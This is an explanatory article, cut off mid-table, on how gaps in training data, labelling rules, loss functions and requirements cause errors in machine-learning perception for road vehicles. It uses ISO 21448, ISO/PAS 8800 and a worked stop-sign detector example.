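# Specification insufficiency in machine-learning training: how gaps in data, loss functions and labelling rules cause output errors

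## How a trained model is told what to do

Machine learning produces software from examples. To make a program that recognises stop signs, developers collect photographs of roads, mark the signs in them, and run a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose mathematical function until its outputs agree with the marks. Engineers call the finished function a model. The developers' intentions shape the model only through the training specification, which consists of the photographs, the marks, the measure of agreement, the form of the function, and the written requirements behind them.

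A training specification can leave something out or state it wrongly. A model that fits such a specification closely may still misclassify a road sign, even though no component has broken and the code has no mistakes. Safety engineers, especially those who work on road vehicles, call such an omission or error an insufficiency of specification if it can contribute to dangerous behaviour. These insufficiencies arise during ordinary steps of development.

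### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label, the answer the developers want. Annotators usually supply the labels by hand, working from a written list of classes and rules. Before any computation, people decide where and when to gather the inputs and what to put in the list. If the list omits a type of sign, for example, an annotator who sees one must skip it or label it as something else.

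Next the developers choose an architecture, the general form of the function f. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters (written θ), and a neural network for images typically has millions of them. The architecture determines which relations between input and label the function can express, whatever values the parameters take.

The loss function turns agreement with the labels into a number. For classification, a common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.30. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples small:

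L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

In this basic form, the loss is calculated only from the model's predictions on the training examples. A road condition that appears in no example adds nothing to the loss, so training does not directly adjust the model to handle it. Every example also has the same weight unless the developers decide otherwise. If the model gives the correct label the same probability in both cases, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit adds exactly as much to the loss as mistaking one wildlife warning for another.

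Fitting is the search for those parameters. They start at random values or at values carried over from an earlier model. For each parameter, a computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Developers decide how large the shifts are, when to stop, and whether to alter the images during fitting, which is called augmentation.

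Different decisions produce different models, and developers have to choose among them. A model's loss on the examples used to fit it is a poor guide, because a flexible function can match accidental details of those examples (overfitting). Developers therefore fit the models on training data and compare them on separate validation data. The best model's validation score slightly overstates its performance, because its lead over the other candidates is partly due to luck on that particular set. Developers therefore keep a third set, the test data, to evaluate the chosen model once at the end. People also decide how to split the data, which score to use and what score is good enough.

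### The contrast with written code

In conventional software development, by contrast, an engineer writes a requirement, for example that a warning must sound if a door is open while the car is moving faster than 5 km/h. A programmer implements the requirement in a few lines of code, a reviewer checks the code against the requirement, and a tester tries it at 4, 5 and 6 km/h.

Written requirements can have gaps too. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard for driving functions that depend on sensing their surroundings, gives the example of an adaptive cruise control that drives too close to the vehicle in front because its following distance is incompletely specified. But a colleague can read that requirement and question it. Nobody can write a requirement that defines a stop sign in terms of pixels, so developers use examples instead. After training,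 no parameter corresponds in any obvious way to a requirement, so a reviewer cannot compare the model with the requirements line by line. Reviewers can still inspect the data, the labelling rules and the loss, but beyond that the developers must rely largely on tests. These tests are also weaker evidence than tests of written code. The person who tested the code at 4 km/h can see from it that 4.5 km/h will give the same result, whereas a model may give different labels to two photographs that look alike to a human.

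### A stop-sign detector and its requirements

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows one component, a detector, from the safety of the vehicle down to the detector's data. The detector is a worked example, not a product on the road. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the use case to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

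A video camera on a self-driving vehicle delivers a stream of frames. The first processing stage evens out light levels and removes sensor noise. It may also reject unusable images, such as very dark ones, and the vehicle can then go into a safe state. The second stage draws a bounding box, a rectangle defined by its corner coordinates, around each object it finds. The third stage labels the contents of each box using the list of traffic signs. The results go into a database of objects around the vehicle, which also takes in data from other channels. A decision component determines the vehicle's actions from that database.

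The signs on the list depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, traffic and time under which a driving system is designed to work. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the ODD is a written decision and can have omissions. Hawkins expects developers to add to it gradually as they learn which features of the surroundings affect the detector.

The chain of requirements begins with a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which sets a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving. Hawkins gives no figure. Engineers can then calculate a tolerable probability of missing any single sign from the number of signs the vehicle should expect to meet over that distance. But the detector processes frames, and each sign appears in many of them. The system architect therefore has to decide how many frames with a detection the decision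 component needs for each sign, and how far from the sign those detections must occur. That distance depends on the vehicle's maximum speed and its worst braking on a bad road. The later requirements, including those for the data, follow from these decisions.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Safety requirement 1 | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign stands within 80 metres on the planned path |
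| Safety requirement 2 | A limit on detections of stop signs that do not exist |
| Safety requirement 3 | Detected position no more than 1.2 metres from the true one |
| Machine-learning requirement 1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Machine-learning requirement 2 | The same score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
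| Data requirement 1 | Images representative of those from the vehicle's own camera |
| Data requirement 2 | Only signs that occur on UK roads |
| Data requirement 3 | Boxes that enclose the whole sign, hidden parts included |
| Data requirement 4 | Equally many samples of every sign |
| Data requirement 5 | Samples for each viable combination of the conditions in machine-learning requirement 2 |

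Safety requirement 2 exists because a vehicle that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, but its wording is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99% of such frames must be free of false detections. It could also mean that the model must not report a false detection with more than 99% confidence, which would allow any number of them at 98%. The first meaning is surely the intended one, but a developer has to guess that.

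Mean average precision, the measure in the two machine-learning requirements, is a single score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. This one score on images replaces three separate limits on the road, so Hawkins asks developers to justify that a score of 0.90 ensures that all three are met. The data requirements then translate the score into instructions for the people who collect and label the images. They cover the relevance of the data (requirements 1 and 2), its accuracy (3), its balance across classes (4) and its completeness across conditions (5).

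At each level, the engineers replace a statement about danger with one about something closer to the data, and anything they omit at one level is missing from all the levels below. For example, the list of conditions in machine-learning requirement 2, which Hawkins describes as simplified, does not include snow. Data requirement 5 refers to that list, so a team could satisfy the data requirement without any snowy images.

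Once the requirements are set, the developers assemble data. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, taken on roads in Germany. His names for the three datasets differ from the usual ones. Development data are used for training, internal test data (20% of the images in each class) for validation, and verification data for the final test. The team starts from YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used type of detector, with parameters from an autonomous truck's perception system, and trains many candidates. It keeps those that meet both machine-learning requirements on the internal test data and selects the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. To decide which trade-off is best, the team has to judge how one missed frame and one false stop would each affect the vehicle, because the answer can't be calculated from the images alone.

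People outside the development team create the verification data, including images at the extremes of the listed conditions and combinations that experts consider hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. ISO/PAS 8800 also adapts test-design techniques from conventional automotive software, such as analysing boundary values and making educated guesses about likely errors. In Hawkins's example, the selected model maintains the required 0.90 until artificial haze, which stands in for fog, reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. For thicker fog, the developers can gather more data, change the design, or negotiate a narrower requirement with the vehicle engineers so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

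### From a missed sign to a hazard

Suppose that the finished vehicle approaches a junction in thick fog, and a branch hides half of the stop sign. In the terms of ISO 21448, the fog and the branch are the triggering condition, meaning the circumstances that activate a weakness already present in the system. That weakness is a functional insufficiency. It may be an insufficiency of specification, such as a data requirement that omitted half-hidden signs in thick fog, or a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as the range of the camera. The detector then returns no box for the sign, and this wrong output from one component is the output insufficiency. With no stop sign in the object database, the decision component does not brake, and the vehicle drives into the junction, which is the hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle.

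The same terms also apply to the opposite error. In one of ISO's examples, an automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

Hazardous behaviour causes harm only if there is something to collide with. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that other people may still avert the accident, as when the driver in front accelerates or changes lane. An output insufficiency can also occur without leading to hazardous behaviour. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies that lead to hazardous behaviour on their own from those that do so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. In the BSI example, a system that also used satellite positioning to estimate whether a stop sign was likely at the junction might compensate for the camera's miss. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality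 Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection with lidar (ranging by laser), therefore treats its results as findings about one element of a system, since tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning all lie between a detector and the vehicle's behaviour.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that a single missed frame may be harmless, because the vehicle can brake harder a moment later, while a miss that persists during the approach can end in a crash. Safety requirement 1 of the BSI detector does not distinguish between these cases. A car at a steady 30 miles an hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds, in which a camera running at an assumed 30 frames a second would record some 180 frames. The requirement tolerates misses in nine of them, which hardly matter if they are scattered over the approach. But a detector that found nineteen signs in every frame and missed a twentieth sign altogether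 would also score 95%, if each sign appeared in equally many frames, and the vehicle would drive past the missed sign. The per-frame figure therefore protects the original limit, missed signs per 1,000 miles, only if misses do not cluster, and fog and branches make them cluster.

Engineers can also trace a risk in a vehicle's behaviour back to its training data. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) considers an automated vehicle that cannot predict what a pedestrian hidden from view will do. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area, and the analysis attributes the risk to an insufficient definition of the environment that leaves out occlusions. If machine-learning models handle perception and decisions, the remedy includes requiring the training data to contain labelled occluded areas.

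### Three standards and their status

Three ISO documents address different sources of risk in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or crashing firmware, and assumes that the intended function is safe if it works as specified. ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain in a system without such faults. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both standards for components that use AI. The boundary between the first two is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions a cracked lens that lets in moisture, where a hardware fault and an environmental condition act together.

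ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 are all under revision. ISO added ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), to its list of standards to be revised on 14 October 2025 and opened the study of a working draft for the new edition on 3 July 2026. The 2022 text remains the published one. ISO/PAS 8800 joined the list on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. These are the first two parts of a planned series of full international standards on the same subject as ISO/PAS 8800. A new version of the ISO 26262 vocabulary, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was at the working-draft stage on 3 March 2026.

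## What counts as an insufficiency of specification

When a vehicle misses a stop sign, the right repair depends on the cause. If the requirements omitted half-hidden signs, engineers have to change the requirements. If the camera cannot see far enough, they need a better camera or a slower vehicle, and if a memory chip has failed, they need a new chip. ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 have a separate term for each cause, but the boundaries between the terms are less firm than the definitions suggest, especially for a component that learns from examples.

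### The definitions

ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or an inability to deal with foreseeable indirect misuse, "when activated by one or more triggering conditions". Indirect misuse makes the vehicle's error harder to correct without causing it, as when a driver who should be supervising the system falls asleep. Because the definition says "possibly incomplete", it also covers a specification that is complete but wrong. ISO's two examples are the cruise control with the incompletely specified following distance and a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

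A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to the same outcomes when a triggering condition activates it. ISO's examples are limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation. Its scope places performance insufficiencies in a vehicle's electronic elements, whereas an insufficiency of specification can lie either in an element or in the function of the vehicle as a whole, so a detector can have both kinds.

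Under both definitions, a gap in the list of signs counts as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to unhandled misuse. Until engineers establish that it can, ISO calls it a "potential insufficiency of specification". A gap can count even if nobody has noticed it, because an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in the system's life.

ISO also uses "specification" broadly. Many companies reserve the word for one document, but ISO includes the requirements that engineers derive from that document, from assumptions about other components or from safety analyses. The data requirements of the BSI detector are derived in this way, so leaving snow out of its list of conditions could be an insufficiency of specification even if the requirements for the whole vehicle are sound.

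ISO 21448 leaves the definition of a fault to ISO 26262, which defines it as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. A fault may be random, like a worn-out chip, or systematic, like a programming mistake in every copy of the software. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which means that a system fails or behaves in an unintended way "with respect to its design intent". An insufficiency of specification undermines ISO 26262's assumption that a system is safe if it works as specified.

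ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. Like a systematic fault, a gap in the requirements comes from a human decision and affects every vehicle built to them. ISO separates the two because they need different countermeasures, so the distinction is partly about which of two standards covers a problem.

The boundary between specification and performance is no easier to draw. ISO classes the uncommon road sign as an insufficiency of specification. But when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, ISO attributes the error to a performance insufficiency, giving "misclassification by algorithm" as an example. If the developers never asked for training images of signs beside highways, the error could equally result from a gap in the data requirements. The example does not give the reason for the misclassification, so an engineer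 cannot tell which term applies.

### The safety contract

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses a safety requirement as a contract between a machine-learning system and its surroundings:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, and M(i) is the output of the system M for input i. A stands for assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the vehicle, and G for a guarantee about the output. For every input i that meets the assumptions, the output must satisfy the guarantee. For the BSI detector, A(i) might be that frame i comes from the vehicle's own camera, within the ODD, and shows a stop sign within 80 metres on the planned path. G might be that the output contains a box labelled "stop sign" within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position.

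No detector will satisfy this for every frame, so Burton also gives a version with probabilities. Among the inputs that satisfy A, each weighted by how likely the vehicle is to meet it, the share that also satisfies G must reach an acceptance criterion, AC:

P(G | A) ≥ AC

For the stop-sign detector, AC would be 0.95. Nobody can know exactly how likely each scene is on real roads, so engineers count failures in a test sample instead:

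λ = (inputs for which A is true and G is false) / (inputs for which A is true)

They then check that 1 − λ is greater than AC. This count gives every test input the same weight, so it approximates the failure rate on the road only if inputs occur in the test set in roughly the same proportions as on the road.

The contract can fail to protect people if A omits real conditions, G is wrong, or M violates a correct G. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 frames with stop signs, 100 of them in thick fog, and that the detector misses 30 of the 900 clear frames and 40 of the foggy ones. Then λ is 0.07, and the detector fails with 93%. If the developers exclude thick fog from the assumptions, only the clear frames count, so λ drops to 0.033 and the same detector passes with 96.7%. The detector is still just as dangerous in fog, but the contract guarantees nothing there, because an implication with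 a false condition is true whatever the output. If the vehicle does drive in thick fog, A omits a real condition and the specification is insufficient.

Excluding fog is legitimate only if something keeps the vehicle out of fog. Human operators used to be responsible for this, as when a pilot decides not to fly in a storm. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous vehicle must enforce its own limits and respond acceptably when an unforeseen event pushes it outside them.

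A wrong guarantee is harder to detect, because the system can satisfy it perfectly. One manufacturer had to recall a driving system that its programmers had designed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, which is illegal. More often, a guarantee is too vague. Burton gives the example "detect a pedestrian in the road", which does not specify who counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the system must be able to detect, or how many misses in a row are tolerable. A detector that finds nineteen signs in every frame but always misses the twentieth meets the BSI requirement of 95%, but a limit on successive misses would exclude it. Burton suggests that guarantees should also cover robustness to small changes, such as in lighting, and the accuracy of the model's confidence. For example, about 80% of all detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

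In the remaining case, A covers the real conditions and G is correct, but the output violates G. This looks like a performance insufficiency, or a fault if, for example, a memory error has corrupted the parameters. But besides the trained model, Burton's M includes the training data, the architecture, the settings for fitting and any later processing that checks the model's outputs. One of the data requirements behind M may have had a gap, which ISO would call an insufficiency of specification. The contract therefore separates specification from performance only at the level where the engineers wrote it.

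The contract notation also helps with the BSI requirement on false detections, which can be read as either of two guarantees for frames without a stop sign. The first is that the detector reports false signs in fewer than 1% of these frames, and the second is that its confidence in any false sign is limited to 0.99. Neither guarantee implies the other. A detector that reports false signs in 5% of these frames, all at a confidence of 0.98, meets only the second. A detector that reports them in 0.5% of these frames, all at 0.995, meets only the first. Two teams could build these two detectors from the same requirement, and each detector would pass its own team's tests.

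Even the frequency limit is weak on its own. At an assumed 30 frames a second, the camera records 1,800 frames a minute, so a 1% limit allows 18 false signs a minute. That rate is tolerable only if the decision component discards isolated detections.

### The semantic gap

The formula compares M with A and G, but does not compare A and G with what people expect of the vehicle. Engineers have to turn a large number of social and legal expectations, many of them unwritten, into complete and consistent technical requirements. Safety researchers call this difficulty the semantic gap. Unpredictable surroundings widen the gap, and so does machine learning, because developers rely on properties of the training data instead of writing a detailed specification. The gap can also make it unclear who is morally responsible, or legally liable, for what the vehicle does.

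ISO 21448 obscures part of this problem by defining "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", so an intention that nobody wrote down is not part of the intended function. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) separates intention from specification, using an earlier model with three circles for the behaviour that people require, engineers specify and the system implements. A mismatch between required and specified behaviour is a flaw in A or G, and a mismatch between specified and implemented behaviour is a flaw in M.

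They also consider the lack of an explicit specification a strength of neural networks, since it makes the networks suitable for problems that nobody can specify in detail. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 21448 is nevertheless based on the assumption that engineers can make a specification complete enough to rule out unreasonable risk before deployment.

### Four hard cases

At roadworks in Britain, a worker may direct traffic with a round, hand-held board that reads STOP. Suppose the training data contain no such board and the detector misses one. If the list of signs omits the board, G is wrong, as in ISO's example of the uncommon sign. If the list includes the board but the data requirements do not include images of it, the gap is in a derived requirement, which ISO also counts as part of the specification. If the requirements did include such images but the collectors supplied none,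 the written specification is sound and the dataset does not meet it. The mistake looks the same from outside the vehicle in all three cases. If the team then adds plenty of correctly labelled images of the board and the model still misses it, the remaining cause is probably a performance insufficiency.

Abrecht and colleagues discuss a similar case, an unfamiliar sign that orders vehicles to stop. They add that the network may mistake it for another sign that also requires a stop. The output is then wrong but the vehicle behaves correctly, so the gap has not contributed to hazardous behaviour on that occasion.

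Electric scooters became common after developers had collected many of the datasets for detecting road users. Abrecht and colleagues note that a detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. If annotators then find riders in new images but have no class for them, they may label them as pedestrians. The model learns to do the same, and every test counts the answer as correct. M satisfies G, but G is wrong. The difference matters because a pedestrian walks about 1.4 metres per second, while a scooter at 20 km/h travels 5.6 metres per second. This is a clear insufficiency of specification if the vehicle mispredicts where the rider will be. The list of classes may have been adequate when it was written, but the change in traffic made it insufficient.

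A bug in the software that prepares the data can cause errors without any insufficiency of specification. If the bug assigns labels to images at random, the model learns almost nothing and the team notices at once. But if it consistently swaps two classes in the training, validation and test data, the model learns the swap and scores well. The labelling rules are correct, the annotators followed them, and every component in the vehicle works as built. The error comes from an ordinary software defect in a development tool outside the vehicle. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a separate clause for such tools. Calling the error an insufficiency of specification would lead engineers to rewrite correct labelling rules.

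The last case is an image that no human could classify, such as a frame in which low sun has turned the whole sign white. The immediate cause is a limit of the camera, so this is a performance insufficiency. But the specification determines what should happen next. If G requires a correct detection in every such frame, it cannot be met. A better specification would let the first processing stage reject the frame, as Hawkins suggests for very dark images, and would define the vehicle's response. If the specification defines no response and the vehicle carries on as though there were no sign, the specification has also contributed to the hazard. Human performance is only a rough test of what is possible, because an earlier frame or a map may provide the missing information.

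### Whether training data are the specification

The roadworks board and the swapped labels have no agreed classification, because engineers disagree about what training data are. Some regard them as the specification itself. According to *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles*, a trade-press article from All About Industries, "the dataset is part of the specification". Burton comes close to this view when he describes training data as used "in place of a detailed specification" of safe behaviour. The best argument for it is that nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so the model has to learn most of what it knows about stop signs from the images. If a team replaces the images and leaves every document unchanged, the model's behaviour changes. But if the data are the specification, a model that reproduces their labelling errors is correct.

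Abrecht and colleagues treat the data as a statistical sample. A full specification would give the right answer for every input in the ODD, while a dataset gives it for a limited number of them. The written description of the ODD can't specify individual pixels, so it guides data collection, which then brings in random details that nobody specified. This account explains why developers need separate test data and how a label can be wrong, since there is a right answer for it to differ from. Its weakness is that the sample comes from a population that nobody can fully describe. Burton makes the same point about the probabilities in his contract.

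On a third view, the data are part of the implementation, and engineers build them to meet requirements. Burton's formal definitions take this position, despite his other remark, because they place the training data inside M. The headings of the ISO/PAS 8800 draft also suggest it, since they cover dataset requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation, much as for software. UL, a testing and certification company, describes a training set that lacks a type of animal "due to insufficient specification", which makes the specification the cause and the incomplete dataset its effect. The main advantage of this view is that somebody has to check the data against an external standard. But the requirements never cover everything a model learns from its images.

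*What's Really Different with AI?* reproduces a diagram by Burton and Herd that puts data in a separate layer between the task definition and the model. Each layer needs its own argument that it is sufficient. According to the paper, every system on open roads needs a careful definition of its inputs, whether or not it learns, but class labels and dataset coverage are concerns specific to AI.

The choice between these views changes the classification of some errors but not of others:

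| Error | Data are the specification | Data are a sample | Data are implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements omit roadworks boards, and so do the data | Specification | Specification, because the population is wrongly defined | Specification |
| Requirements include the boards, but collectors supply none | Specification | Sampling | Implementation |
| Labelling rules have no class for scooter riders | Specification | Specification | Specification |
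| A bug swaps two classes of label | Specification | Measurement | Fault in a tool |
| Data and labels are good, but the model misses boards | Performance | Performance | Performance |

The views disagree only where a dataset departs from sound written rules. In those cases the implementation view is the most useful, because under it engineers repair the data or the tool and leave the correct rules alone. It also fits ISO 21448 best, because the note that widens the meaning of "specification" mentions derived requirements but not datasets. Many images, however, fall under no specific rule. If a dataset satisfies every written requirement and still causes model errors, the requirements were insufficient, and engineers can often write the missing one only after they have seen the error.

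### Published lists of causes

Several researchers have tried to list what can go wrong before a triggering condition occurs. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency in a deep neural network. They expanded an earlier list of nine concerns to fourteen, in four categories.

| Category | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | An ODD that people can specify only to a very limited degree; data that cover too little of it; changes in the world over time |
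| Data and their preparation | Leakage between datasets; poor labels; biases; mismatch between the data and the domain of use |
| Characteristics of neural networks | Side effects of choices in model building; unreliable estimates of uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Among others, misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; performance evaluation that ignores safety |

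Leakage means that the training and test sets are not independent, for instance because both contain nearly identical frames from one video. Brittleness means that small changes to an image that would not mislead a person can change the network's output.

Abrecht and colleagues start from the sources of errors rather than the wrong outputs because the same wrong output can need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because it has never seen a similar one, or because someone has placed a patch in the scene designed to deceive it. More varied training data may help with the unfamiliar sign. The patch exploits the network's brittleness, so countering it may require training on deliberately deceptive images. A single remedy can also address several concerns. For example, combining the camera with other sensors helps against both deceptive patches and detections that flicker from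 frame to frame.

The four categories do not match ISO's division between specification and performance. The limits of specifying the ODD clearly concern specification, and brittleness mostly concerns performance. Choices in model building include the loss function, which Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge could be seen as a partial specification of the intended behaviour. Leakage may not make the model worse, but it makes the test results unreliable, so an insufficiency of either type can go unnoticed. Misalignment includes what the machine-learning literature calls underspecification, where training can produce models that perform equally well on the chosen measure but fail in different ways.

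ISO/PAS 8800 has its own list of root cause classes. It appears in clause 6.7 of the August 2024 draft, along with a cause-and-effect chain and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. ISO's free preview of the draft includes these headings but not the classes themselves. In the introduction, ISO explains that engineers use the causal model to identify the sources of functional insufficiencies and to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Abrecht and colleagues write that their concept of safety concerns has inspired upcoming standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, so the two lists probably overlap.

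## Missing and unrepresentative training data

A vehicle will meet scenes that are missing from its training set. Many of them cause no trouble, because a model often handles new images correctly if they resemble its training examples. However, Abrecht and colleagues observe that mistakes become more likely when a model keeps receiving unfamiliar images. The type of mistake depends on what the training data lack.

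Hawkins does not name the source of his 52,000 German images. Their number and their 43 classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of 51,840 images that Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in detail in *Man vs. Computer*. The two may still be different datasets, because GTSRB consists of small pictures cropped around single signs, and a detector that draws boxes needs whole road scenes. Either way, GTSRB's documentation shows how gaps arise even in a carefully built dataset.

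### Five kinds of gap

Training data can lack an entire class. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) team recorded signs of 70 classes and discarded the classes with fewer than nine usable signs, which left 43. A classifier trained on this data can only output one of those 43 labels, so it gives any other sign the label of something similar. GTSRB has speed limits of 30 and 50 but not 40, so the classifier would have to give a British 40 sign some other label. A detector can also return no box for a sign from a missing class.

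Training data may contain few or no examples of some conditions. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has no night scenes because it comes from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded in March, October and November. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested pedestrian detectors on images from four driving datasets and found too few images of fog and snow to analyse. Rain appeared in only 277 of the 4,077 images whose weather their annotators could determine. The usual error from such a gap is a missed object, because fog or darkness weakens the contrasts and colours that the detector uses.

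Training data can lack a combination of conditions even if each condition is common. A detector may recognize a stop sign in fog by its octagonal outline, and one with a branch across it by its letters. If fog blurs the letters while a branch breaks up the outline, neither cue is enough. A team that counts foggy images and half-hidden signs separately will not notice that it has no images of half-hidden signs in fog.

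Some cases appear in the training data but are rare. In TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks, cars make up 46.09% of the training labels and bicycles 0.16%, according to *4D-RaDiff* (2025). Bicycles therefore contribute little to the average loss unless developers give them extra weight, and so few examples cannot show the variety of real bicycles. The model may then recognise only bicycles that closely resemble its examples. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a standard network, ResNet50, classified 92.6% of signs correctly in a large benchmark. Its recall, the share of a class's signs that it recognised, averaged only 86.3% across classes. This average counts every class equally, while overall accuracy gives frequent classes more weight, so the network must have done worse on the less frequent classes.

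Finally, the data can come from the wrong place or sensor. Even if such data are plentiful and correctly labelled, they look different from what the vehicle's camera records. *TSCLIP* (2024) compares signs from ten countries and regions, and the stop signs from China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia include text in local languages. A detector that has learned only the English word may miss every stop sign of a particular national design, and a test on images from the country where the training images were taken would not reveal this.

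### Why models are unreliable without examples

Training lowers the loss on the examples, and many different functions can achieve the same low loss. Take a simplified model whose score for "stop sign" depends only on the thickness of the fog, x, and suppose that the training images have x = 0, 1 and 2. If a function f fits these images, so does

g(x) = f(x) + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three values. Halfway between two examples, at x = 1.5, the functions differ by 0.375c. In thicker fog, at x = 3, they differ by 6c, which is sixteen times as much. The data alone therefore cannot determine the score at x = 3. The architecture, the starting values and the fitting procedure determine it, and the developers did not choose these with thick fog in mind.

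*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) presents evidence that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data. The constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any input. For a classifier trained with the logarithmic loss on equal numbers of images of 43 signs, that guess would be a probability of about 2.3% for each sign. Another component could treat such low confidence as a warning.

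The same tendency may be dangerous in a detector. Most positions in a road scene contain no sign, so the best guess without using the image is usually "nothing here". A detector that reverts to this guess in unfamiliar weather is predictable but misses stop signs.

### How a coincidence becomes a shortcut

Suppose most stop signs in the training photographs stand in front of hedges, and few other signs do. Hedges then help predict the label, and training strengthens any feature that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the sign's meaning. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut and the accidental relation behind it a spurious correlation. The trained model may miss a stop sign in front of a white wall, or label another sign as a stop sign because it stands by a hedge. The hedge may have little influence on a clear day but determine the label in fog, when the sign is faint.

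Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied this problem using simple images in which they controlled two properties, such as colour and shape. In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared with only one value of the other property. If every red object is a square, a network can identify the shape from the colour without making a mistake in training. Accuracy fell by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations. Training on four times as many images did not eliminate this drop, because the extra images contained the same combinations.

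Adding new combinations to the training images did improve accuracy. Once the images covered more than three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. A team whose model relies on hedges to recognise stop signs should therefore collect photographs of stop signs without hedges and of other signs with them, since more photographs from the same streets would add little.

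Researchers measure shortcuts by comparing a model's accuracy across groups of images. UrbanCars, a set of artificially composed images, combines two types of car (urban and country), two backgrounds and two kinds of accompanying object, such as a traffic light or a cow, to form eight groups. The accuracy in the worst group shows how much misleading surroundings can affect the answer. A low score on unusual backgrounds alone is weaker evidence because, as *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out, a model may also fail on such images by confusing similar classes. The paper recommends images in which only one visual factor changes at a time.

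### Counting the combinations

Under data requirement 5 of the BSI detector, the data must include samples of "each viable combination" of six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Covering every combination for each of the 43 signs would take at least 74,304 images, so 52,000 images would leave at least 22,304 cases without an example.

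Counting only "viable" combinations reduces the number, but Hawkins does not list which ones this excludes. If the team decides that glare cannot occur in the thickest fog or in the dark, 1,080 combinations remain, or 46,440 cells. That is still more than the roughly 41,600 images left for training after the team sets aside a fifth for internal tests. The decision would also be partly wrong, because oncoming headlights cause glare in the dark. If the team wrongly excludes a combination, counting the remaining cells will not reveal the gap.

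Engineers who test conventional software have long faced the same problem, and they usually settle for pairwise coverage. As *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) defines it, a dataset meets this condition if every combination of two parameter values occurs in it at least once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the general formula for a dataset D:

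CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t values, and Dᵗ is the set of those that occur in D. Pairwise coverage means that t = 2 and the ratio is 1. For the BSI detector, with the type of sign as a seventh feature and no combination excluded, the numbers are:

| Every … must occur | Combinations | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| single level | 64 | 43 |
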